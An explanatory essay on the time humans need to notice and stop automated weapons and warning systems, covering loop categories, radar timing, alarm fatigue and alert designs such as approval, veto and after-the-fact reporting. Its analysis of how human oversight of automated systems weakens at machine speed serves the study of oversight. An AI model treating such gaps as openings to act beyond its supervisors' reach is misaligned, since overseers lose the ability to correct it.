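# Time to human awareness in automated military engagements, and the limits of supervision at machine speed

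## The delay between an automated act and a human who can stop it

Some weapons fire, and some warning systems raise an alarm, without waiting for a person. Warships carry guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles, and armies have batteries that do the same against rockets and aircraft. Usually a person supervises the system and can, in principle, stop it. But that person learns of the machine's act a little after it happens, and must then understand it and respond while the missile is still in flight. The value of the supervision depends on how long these steps take and whether they end before the harm is done.

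### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject sort weapons by where a person is in relation to the "loop" of sensing, choosing a target and firing. The term comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) illustrates it with a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a person is added to a circuit that otherwise runs directly from a sensor to a motor or other actuator.

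With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. For example, a fighter pilot judges that a distant radar contact is hostile and launches a homing missile at it. The missile steers itself, but the pilot chose the target. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which, according to the U.S. Navy, searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets automatically, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the gun works this way because it has to respond faster than people can react. With a human out of the loop, the system fires by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it. The people who launch it do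 not know in advance which radar it will hit.

The pilot and the Harpy are examples from *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), which also counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing on-the-loop defences, which the literature calls supervised autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines these as weapons that let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition doesn't specify a time in seconds or how much damage is acceptable. It may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the policy within 90 days.

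The vocabulary is not settled. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) found no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States agreed on basic elements of a definition in September, but the three loop categories are still not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes. Authors also use the same word for different arrangements. *Warfare* (2026) calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous", a term the Department of Defense reserves for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The word alone therefore does not show whether a person must act before the weapon engages.

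Some weapons are also hard to classify because a person and software appear to share the choice of target. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Operators had directed it towards the station, and investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that software on board then chose the specific target, apparently the propane tanks.

The categories depend mainly on who picks the target rather than on whether anybody can stop the weapon after launch. The pilot's missile counts as in the loop, yet many missiles of that type are "fire and forget", meaning nobody can recall them once they are launched. Some cruise missiles fly for hours, and a few have a radio link through which the crew can redirect them. Two weapons can therefore carry the same label even if the crew can intervene after launch with only one of them. *Humanwashing* similarly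 argues that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells the reader little about the control that person has.

### Two clocks

Two intervals describe the delay more exactly than the labels do. Time to awareness runs from the automated act, or the event that triggers it, until a person who can intervene understands what is happening. It is the sum of four stages. First, a sensor or software registers the act or the fault (detection). The system then presents a message to somebody, as a tone, a light or a line on a screen (alert). That person turns their attention to the message (noticing) and then works out what it means, for instance that the object under fire is a friendly aircraft (understanding).

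Time to intervention is longer. After understanding the situation the person must choose what to do, the order must travel to the weapon, and the weapon must actually stop:

time to awareness = detection + alert + noticing + understanding

time to intervention = time to awareness + decision + transmission + effect

Against this stands the available time, which runs from the same starting point until the harm can no longer be prevented. Supervision can prevent a harm only if

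time to intervention < available time.

The condition is necessary and far from sufficient. A supervisor with plenty of time can still misread the screen or make the wrong choice.

To illustrate the sum, suppose an air-defence battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile and launches an interceptor that will reach it in 20 seconds. The operator can order the interceptor to destroy itself at any time before impact. The durations in this example are invented round numbers and do not describe any real system.

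| Stage | Invented duration (seconds) | Time since launch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 2 | 3 |
| Noticing | 4 | 7 |
| Understanding | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 19 |
| Transmission | 2 | 21 |
| Effect | 1 | 22 |

Time to awareness is 15 seconds, time to intervention is 22, and the available time is 20. The operator learns of the mistake five seconds before impact but cannot prevent it. If noticing took one second instead of four, time to intervention would fall to 19 seconds and the aircraft would survive. Cutting more than two seconds from any other step would have the same result.

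In practice, the length of each stage varies, so averages can mislead. Suppose the operator notices the alert within one second nine times out of ten, but takes 30 seconds the tenth time because of another screen. The average time to notice is 3.9 seconds, almost the same as in the table, and the average time to intervention is 21.9 seconds, which is too long, even though this operator saves the aircraft nine times out of ten. The important measure is how often the total stays under the limit, which cannot be determined from an average alone.

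The available time and the operator's reaction time must also be measured from the same moment. If the false contact appears on the operator's screen ten seconds before the launch, and both measurements start there, the available time is 30 seconds, and an operator who needs 22 seconds has eight to spare. Measuring the available time from the first radar contact but the reaction time from the launch would make the supervision look better than it is.

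The damage also depends on whether a stop order reaches missiles in flight or only blocks new launches. Suppose the battery launches another interceptor every ten seconds, each at a different friendly aircraft. Three interceptors have left by the time the order takes effect, at 22 seconds. One aircraft is lost if the order reaches missiles in flight, but all three are lost if it only blocks new launches. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a failing system could do before an operator could correct it. Damage potential grows with the delay, the speed of the engagements, the amount of ammunition on board and the weapon's range.

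Scharre illustrates this with a self-driving car that has a steering wheel and a brake. The wheel gives only an "illusion of control" to an inattentive driver in dense traffic at highway speed, but it may add real safety in a slow car with an attentive driver. Both cars have a human on the loop, and they differ only in how much time the driver needs to react and how much is available.

### Whose awareness counts

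The human who can stop an automated act may be an operator at a console, a commander or a head of government, and the delay is different for each. The operator is usually the first to know but may control only one weapon. A commander who depends on the operator's report has to wait for the operator to understand the problem and then report it, but can halt many weapons at once. This matters because, as Scharre points out, identical systems are likely to share the same software flaw, so a fault in one battery may be present in all of them.

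Word of an engagement reaches a head of government through a longer chain, too late to save the aircraft in the example. A president might still prevent the retaliation that follows or, where the automated system is a warning network, a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm. There are 20 seconds to save the aircraft, but there could be hours before the country that lost it retaliates.

If the operator in the example needs permission to abort the interceptor, and calling the commander takes another 30 seconds (also an invented figure), time to intervention rises to 52 seconds and the aircraft is lost. The commander can still stop a neighbouring battery that has not yet fired. The statement that "a human knew within a minute" therefore means little unless it is clear which human knew and what harm could still be prevented.

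### Approval, veto and damage control

A person who is aware of the situation before the weapon fires can approve or refuse the shot. Someone who becomes aware during the engagement can veto it, and someone who becomes aware afterwards can only limit the damage by ceasing fire, warning other units and explaining the mistake to the other side.

In a 2015 talk published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre described the in-the-loop machine as one that stops and waits for a person, and the on-the-loop machine as one that does not wait. A slow response therefore leaves a ship undefended when the machine needs approval, and lets a wrong shot go ahead when the person has only a veto.

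Militaries put people on the loop, where they can veto a shot but don't have to approve it, mainly because approval can take too long. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre explained that a person who had to see the danger, decide and press a button would be too late against some threats. But a veto requires much the same noticing, understanding and deciding as approval, often within the same few seconds. When there is no time to approve a shot, there is probably little time to veto it.

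Two things make the delay less serious. A supervisor has to veto only the wrong shots, and can switch the system off in advance when a doubtful situation is building up. Stopping a second wrong shot is also worthwhile, even when it is too late to stop the first. Scharre and Horowitz base their case on this ability to end later engagements, and accept that controllers of these defences may be too late for the first inappropriate one. Scharre's later paper calls the human a "fail-safe" in this sense, someone who limits the damage from a failure without necessarily preventing it. The benefit is real, but it is smaller than the phrase "a human can intervene" suggests, and it does not help the people hit by the first shot.

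Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, takes a harder line, arguing that an action the machine completes before anyone can intervene was in practice taken without authority, because the commander answers for the consequence but never made the decision. One reply is that the commander made a decision earlier, by switching the system on. US policy leans this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the human judgment that the policy requires covers how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, and does not mean manual control. Whether a decision in advance is enough is part of the dispute over meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for it to count as their decision. There is less to dispute about the timing. When people need more time to intervene than is available,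 they can control that shot only through what they did before it.

### Where the worry comes from

Concern about this delay comes partly from older research on people who supervise automatic machines, much of it in aviation and industry. About four decades ago the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more reliable the automation is, the less often a person has to take over, and the less practised that person is when they do. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later found that people who oversee a usually correct system stop checking it properly, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training does little to correct it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which draws on both, adds that a human approval step in a very fast process becomes a bottleneck, so organisations tend to remove it. People move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring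 the system and intervening if needed ("on the loop"), and then to receiving a summary afterwards. Reliable automation can make people slower to notice and understand a problem, while faster machines leave them less time to do so.

Current practice shows signs of such a drift. The Cipher Brief contrasts Ukraine's Avengers system, which picks out possible targets in video for people to validate, with the Ukrainian Octopus interceptor drone, which is designed to operate without human approval for each interception. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

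The other source is the writing of Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who also worked at the Pentagon. In a 2016 paper, he sets law and morality aside and treats autonomous weapons as a safety problem. He argues that a key part of the risk is the delay between the start of a failure and the operator's corrective action, which he attributes to slow communications and the time a person needs to recognise the failure and find a remedy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he extended the concern to whole forces, comparing a possible "flash war", in which automated forces escalate before people can step in, to the crashes that automated stock trading has caused within moments.

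No official statistic of the delay exists, partly because a weapon's log can record when it fired and when a stop order arrived, but not when a person understood the situation. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes that published information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack, let alone how quickly they reacted. Any estimate has to combine missile flight times, laboratory experiments on attention and accident inquiries. Each of these sources usually covers only one or two stages of the delay, under different conditions, so the total depends partly on assumptions.

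## How much time an engagement leaves

The time a defence has to respond to a missile depends first on how far away the missile is when a sensor detects it and how fast it flies. Even a powerful radar gives late warning of a missile that skims the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close.

### The radar horizon

The greatest distance at which a radar can see a low-flying target is approximately

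d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometres, h₁ the height of the antenna in metres and h₂ the height of the target in metres. The factor would be 3.57 if radar waves travelled in straight lines, but the air bends them slightly downwards, so they reach a little beyond the visible horizon.

For a radar antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile flying 5 metres above it, the radar horizon is about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in about 84 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes about 25 seconds.

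A taller mast helps only a little, because the distance to the radar's horizon grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling that height to 30 metres adds 22 seconds against the slower missile and fewer than seven against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km for the same missile, which gives 13 minutes at the slower speed, provided the radar can pick the missile out from the waves.

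The crew gets only part of this time. The radar has to observe the contact repeatedly to build a track, which is an estimate of its position, course and speed. The interceptor also needs time to fly out, and the interception must happen far enough from the ship that debris is unlikely to hit it. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that building the track takes 5 seconds, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and the last acceptable interception point is 3 km from the ship. The slower missile reaches that point 74 seconds after it crosses the horizon. Subtracting 5 seconds for the track and 3 for the interceptor's flight leaves 66 seconds for a person to notice, understand and approve.

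A captain would usually like to be able to fire again if the first interceptor misses. If it takes 3 seconds to see whether it has missed, the first shot has to leave much earlier:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 84 s | 25 s |
| Left for a person, one shot | 66 s | 14 s |
| Left for a person, with time for a second shot | 58 s | 2 s |

Against the faster missile, the first interception must happen 9 km out. The interceptor therefore has to launch when the missile is still 18 km away, seven seconds after it appears. Building the track takes five of those seconds.

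The table shows only the time to approve a shot. A crew cannot recall a shell fired from a gun, but if they can abort an interceptor in flight, they can stop a wrong shot until the interceptor reaches its target, which in the example is between 3 and 9 seconds after launch.

### Vehicles, bases and ships at close range

Engagements by active protection systems, which armoured vehicles carry against rockets and anti-tank missiles, leave the least time. A sensor on the vehicle detects the projectile, and the system fires a blast or fragments at it before it hits. A grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second. Dean (2024), in *Active protection systems*, reports that StrikeShield reacts in 560 microseconds, according to its manufacturer, Rheinmetall, and that the French Diamant needs less than a tenth of a second.

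An active protection system that reacts faster can stop missiles launched from closer range. Feickert's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) cites Congressional Budget Office calculations that a system needing 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one needing half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. Either system would be useless if a person had to approve the shot. All 17 models surveyed in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) can complete an engagement on their own. The crew's decision is whether to have the system on. Feickert notes that soldiers may have to switch it off near infantry or civilians, whom the explosion could injure.

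Guns that protect bases against rockets and mortar bombs have somewhat longer. Ballistics gives a rough upper limit. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile that leaves at an angle θ and lands R metres away is in the air for

time of flight = √(2R × tan θ / g)

seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 45 degrees, this is about 20 seconds for a range of 2 km and 29 seconds for 4 km. A mortar firing more steeply gives more time. The radar uses up part of the flight to find and track the bomb, however, and the gun can hit it only near the end.

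The published figures for ships' close-in guns mostly describe the machine's response time. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found reported response times of around six seconds for several short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper gun and the Rapier missile, and 9 to 10 seconds for the long-range Russian S-400. These numbers come partly from marketing material, and Bode and Watts treat their catalogue as indicative.

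A system's response time runs from detection to engagement in automatic mode, so it is closer to the time a supervisor has to prevent the launch than to the time before the missile arrives. If the system fires six seconds after it detects something, the supervisor has to notice, understand and veto within those six seconds, even when the missile is still a minute away. Sometimes the missile is too close for the system to wait any longer. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 2 km in under seven seconds, and one at 1,000 metres per second crosses them in two.

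The rules for firing are correspondingly simple. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed lies between set limits. Crews can adjust these limits before an engagement, which probably gives them more influence than they have during it. Few close-in guns carry equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The land-based Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also fire at small boats. SIPRI suggests that the land-based version is more restricted because the risk of hitting the wrong target is higher on land.

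Governments do not always describe close-in guns as on-the-loop weapons. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament that a human must authorise weapons release even for the Phalanx. His statement fits the gun's automatic mode only if "authorise" can mean switching the gun on.

### Aegis

Aegis is the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

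The best public figure for how long a destroyer's crew has to respond comes from the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen fired ballistic missiles at ships. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS in February 2024 that a missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot, or between an eighth and a fifth of the flight, The Palestine Chronicle reported. These are an experienced commander's estimates, not measurements, and the 75 seconds cannot hold for every launch. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of the programme, gives the missile's speed as about 3,000 miles an hour and the range of some Houthi missiles as up to about 300 miles. At that speed, a missile travels only about 60 miles in 75 seconds, and a 300-mile flight would take six minutes.

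Aegis can run with a human in the loop or on the loop. According to SIPRI, the Navy reserves the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, including the sea-skimming kind in the calculation above. A commander decides whether to activate the system and can stop it at any time.

Crews can also set rules for the machine in advance. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for Navy combat-system manuals, describes how crews enter "doctrine" that selects and adjusts the automated reactions to threats. For example, a captain might permit automatic fire only at fast, low objects approaching from one direction. This lets the captain make part of the decision without time pressure, but the rule can cover only situations the captain foresaw.

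Leaving the decision to people does not guarantee a good one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, not the ship's Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker.

### Patriot

Patriot, the US Army's defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

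Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, criticises its automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", meaning that operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement short of stopping it. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, so mistaken identity is much more likely. The Army's guidance at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

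A crew that can flip the switch may still need authority from elsewhere to fire. After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can ask for permission. Earlier in the war, commanders had tried a compromise, leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby to get a second look before anything fired. But an order to ready the launchers then amounted to an order to shoot.

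In June 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said afterwards that they knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds" to succeed or fail. The two minutes covered the whole engagement, so the crews had less than that to decide. They were also expecting the attack. Headquarters had told them to point their batteries north, and Caine, quoted in The War Zone, said soldiers outside turned a key that gave a lieutenant inside the vehicle control of the missiles. The crews therefore understood much of the situation before the first missile appeared, whereas a battery surprised by the same attack would have had to work it out within the two minutes.

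### Many targets, and missiles during launch

The number of targets can shorten the time as much as their speed does. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and is 3 km away when the radar detects it leaves one minute to respond. If thirty arrive together and one operator approves each shot separately, each drone gets two seconds. The operator could instead use the whole minute to approve fire at the group, but would then have to accept the machine's judgment that every object in it is hostile. In a ten-hour Houthi attack that Task & Purpose describes, twelve drones and two cruise missiles came at an average of one every 43 minutes. The same crew would have had far less time for each weapon if all fourteen had arrived within a minute.

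President Trump's January 2025 order on missile defence called for space-based interceptors. These would have to hit a long-range missile while its motors are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. Suppose the motors burn for 180 seconds and the sensors need 45 seconds to confirm the launch and build a track. The interceptor then has 135 seconds to reach the missile, or 105 if a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot.

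The delay reduces each interceptor's reach by 22% and the area it can cover by about 40%. Keeping the same coverage would take roughly 65% more satellites. These figures ignore the time an interceptor needs to accelerate. A planner could therefore keep a person in the loop by paying for more satellites. When an official says there is no time for human approval in such a system, this may partly mean that the extra satellites would cost too much.

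### When speed is a choice

Defenders automated out of necessity. Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the United States to automate air defence, according to CNAS (2021), and Bode and Watts trace the Phalanx to the sinking of an Israeli destroyer by low-flying missiles in 1967. But they also call the demand for ever faster reactions a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. This seems too strong for a ship that faces a supersonic missile, since the attacker sets the speed. It is more persuasive where the defender could gain time by detecting the attack earlier, or where there is no incoming weapon.

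Robotic sentry guns can leave an operator minutes to decide whether to fire. South Korea's Super aEgis II can detect a person 3 km away by day, according to its manufacturer. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need almost 17 minutes to reach it. The time is shorter if the person has a rifle, but an operator can usually still watch and warn first. The manufacturer designed the gun to work fully autonomously, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. SIPRI reports that all users have since set it so that an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire.

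Strikes on people, vehicles and buildings often leave hours for a human decision. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that AI-assisted targeting allowed American forces to strike targets in Iran in 2026 faster than people alone could have sustained. A side that decides faster can hit more targets before the enemy adapts. But taking another ten minutes to decide whether to strike a warehouse usually only slows the attack, while a delay in defending a ship could mean losing it. The group's proposal for a minimum human decision time therefore exempts time-critical defences.

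Mobile missile launchers fall in between, because their crews can fire and drive off within minutes. Waiting for human approval may mean losing the target and facing its next missile. That is a serious danger, but whether it justifies a strike without approval also depends on the value of the target and the risk of a mistake. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) suggests a default that fits these cases, requiring a person's active consent unless the time left is close to zero, as it may be against hypersonic weapons.

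## How alert systems decide when a person is told

Much of the time available to respond in an engagement can pass before the operator knows anything is wrong. Software usually monitors the sensors and raises an alert when the evidence passes a preset threshold. A lower threshold gives the operator more time but also more false alarms, and people who have heard many false alarms may respond to the next alert slowly or not at all.

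### A threshold on noisy evidence

Birds can look like a missile on radar, and a missile can go undetected among the waves. If software scores each object by how threatening it looks, attacks tend to score higher than harmless objects, but the scores overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of such decisions, distinguishes four outcomes. An alert is a hit if the object is an attack and a false alarm if it is harmless. Silence is a miss if the object is an attack and a correct rejection if it is harmless. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of attacks that set off an alert) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless objects that do).

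How well the sensor tells the two groups apart is a separate matter. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A system that catches 80% of attacks and flags 40% of harmless objects has a d′ of about 1.1. Raising its threshold until it flags only 10% of harmless objects would cut the hit rate to about 43%.

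The system needs better evidence to improve one rate without worsening the other, and gathering it usually takes time. If each sweep of the radar gives an independent reading of the same quality, d′ grows with the square root of the number of sweeps. After four sweeps it has doubled, and the system can catch about 82% of attacks while flagging 10% of harmless objects. At one sweep per second, the three extra sweeps take three seconds. The crew facing the faster missile in the earlier example had time for this if they planned a single shot, which gave them 14 seconds to approve it, but not if they wanted time for a second shot, which left them only two.

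Waiting helps less when the errors repeat. A friendly aircraft with a broken identification transponder looks just as suspicious on the fourth sweep as on the first. But some apparent threats go away by themselves, as when an aircraft heading for a ship turns away. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a 2026 driving study, points out that a very early warning is more likely to be false because the danger may disappear before it reaches the driver.

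A system can also have two thresholds, a low one that prompts the crew to look at a track and a higher one that readies a launcher. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, recommends a similar separation for governments in a crisis. A mistaken internal alert does little harm, but troop movements that the other side can see may provoke a reaction before anyone understands the original warning.

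### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1 track in 100,000 is a real attack, and a system raises an alert for 99% of attacks and for 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks. Out of 10 million tracks, 100 are attacks. The system raises alerts for 99 of them and for about 10,000 harmless tracks, so only about 1% of its alerts are for real attacks.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

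where p is the share of tracks that are attacks (the base rate), H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Researchers call the result the positive predictive value. Catching every attack would barely change it here. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent of the first's, and the system raises an alert only when both sensors detect an attack. About 91% of alerts are then real, and the system still catches 98% of attacks. Two radars are not much better than one, however, if the same decoy can fool both.

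The share of alerts that are real also changes with the situation. During a raid in which 1 track in 10 is hostile, 99% of the original system's alerts are real. A crew used to quiet days may therefore be too slow to believe an alert when a raid begins, and a crew that has just fought off a raid may be too quick to believe one about a friendly aircraft.

A system whose alerts are 99% false can still be worth having. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to investigate about a hundred false alarms to find one real attack. But this calculation assumes that the operator responds to the hundredth alert as promptly as to the first.

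### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) tested in a laboratory how the share of warnings that were real affected how quickly people responded. They rewarded participants both for accuracy in a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants mostly responded at once when at least 39% of warnings were real, but mostly responded slowly when only 25% were, the lowest share tested.

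Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. A container came up for inspection about every ten seconds, and participants had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic for another task. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The share of faulty containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

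In the second half of the experiment, participants responded to almost all alarms when at least 70% were true, but to about 16% when 10% were true. Of the 35 people in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

Participants may have had good reason to ignore alarms. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so ignoring alarms that were mostly false earned them more points and left more time for arithmetic. Getty and colleagues also found that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the rewards offered. A ship's crew has much more to lose from a miss than from a false alarm, so it would presumably ignore fewer alarms than the students did.

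The students could not check whether an alarm was true. In later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants who could check alarms against other data ignored far fewer of them, though the workload from other tasks affected how they responded. Checking makes a response more likely, but it also lengthens the understanding stage.

The ability to check may also explain an encouraging result from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts of possible collisions at five facilities. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert, presumably because they were watching the aircraft themselves. The alerts were also true far more often than the alarms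 people ignored most in the laboratory.

Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They classed 87% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, as "nonactionable", meaning that they called for no intervention or consultation. Many of these alarms were technically correct. They then measured how long nurses outside the room took to come or look in after a potentially critical alarm:

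| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median (minutes) | Intensive care: 75% answered within (minutes) | Ward: median (minutes) | Ward: 75% answered within (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

On the ward, the median response was fastest after the most alarms, but the slower responses became much slower, which the median alone does not show.

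The nurses with the most alarms may have been busier, and the sample was too small to separate the two explanations. A larger study by the same team found no effect on response time from nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that response time did vary with how long nurses had already been working and how many patients each had. The laboratory finding that people ignore alarms that are usually false is therefore better supported than the claim that each additional false alarm slows professionals down.

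Raising the threshold can do harm because it causes more misses. Wickens and Colcombe concluded in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) that systems prone to misses hurt performance, and that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The base-rate example above has 10,000 false alarms for every miss, so their result is little evidence of whether a crew could cope with it. Adjusting the threshold to the situation may work better. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default alarm settings and 15 with settings adapted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

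### Alarm floods

Even true alarms cause delay if they arrive faster than a person can handle them. Suppose an alarm sounds every 30 seconds and each takes 40 seconds to handle. Each alarm then waits ten seconds longer than the one before, and the twentieth waits more than three minutes. If an alarm sounded only once a minute, none would wait.

Experiments at Louisiana State University found a similar pattern. According to Control Design, a trade magazine, students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms per 10 minutes, and their performance held steady up to 10, but alarms began to queue at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* recommends at most one alarm a minute for operators of liquid pipelines. It also found that at the highest rate, a display grouping alarms by category worked better than one listing them in order of arrival.

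This matches an industry guideline of at most 10 alarms in the ten minutes after a plant upset. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that two analyses of human performance limits supported the guideline. Alarm rates in serious emergencies can be many times higher. In a test of alarm displays described in *Chemical Processing*, simulated floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, or one every five or six seconds.

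Removing unimportant alarms may help mainly by making alarms arrive more slowly. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues asked people to pick out target alarms, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds. This rate affected how many targets people detected, but the proportion of targets did not. This suggests that an air-defence crew could find thirty alerts in a minute as hard to handle when all are correct as when only one matters.

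### Four ways to tell a person

When the alert concerns the machine's own action, designers must also decide whether the machine waits for an answer.

| Design | When the person learns of the act | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Request approval | Before it happens | The machine does not act |
| Announce and allow a veto | Shortly before or during it | The machine acts |
| Report afterwards | At the next report | The act is already complete |
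| Report only exceptions | Soon if the software flags it, otherwise late or never | The act stands |

When a system must ask for approval, the whole delay comes before it acts, and requests that arrive quickly form a queue. A September article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people with such a queue will bundle or defer decisions to relieve the bottleneck. The operator facing thirty drones, for example, might approve fire at the whole group.

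A veto is usable only if the warning is long enough for the operator to act on it. In the invented 20-second engagement, the operator needed 19 seconds after the alert appeared for a stop order to take effect. With a ten-second countdown, that operator would know about the launch but could not stop it in time. A 25-second countdown would leave six seconds to spare, though the incoming missile might arrive too soon for a countdown that long.

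In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli proposes that a machine pause for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort unless a person authorises the action. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead automatically. Aborting by default suits a drone about to strike a building better than a ship under missile attack, where inaction could mean losing the ship.

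When a machine reports its acts afterwards, people don't learn of them until the report arrives. If it acts at an even rate and sends a summary every hour, the average act is half an hour old before anyone can read about it. People can still use such reports to prevent a repetition. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork with AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, treats constraints set beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards as all necessary, because each has its own limits.

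Reporting only exceptions takes up the least human attention, but it depends on the software identifying its own doubtful cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and flags 15 of the wrong ones for a person who reviews each within a minute. The average time to awareness for reported errors is then under a minute, but that average excludes the five errors nobody has noticed.

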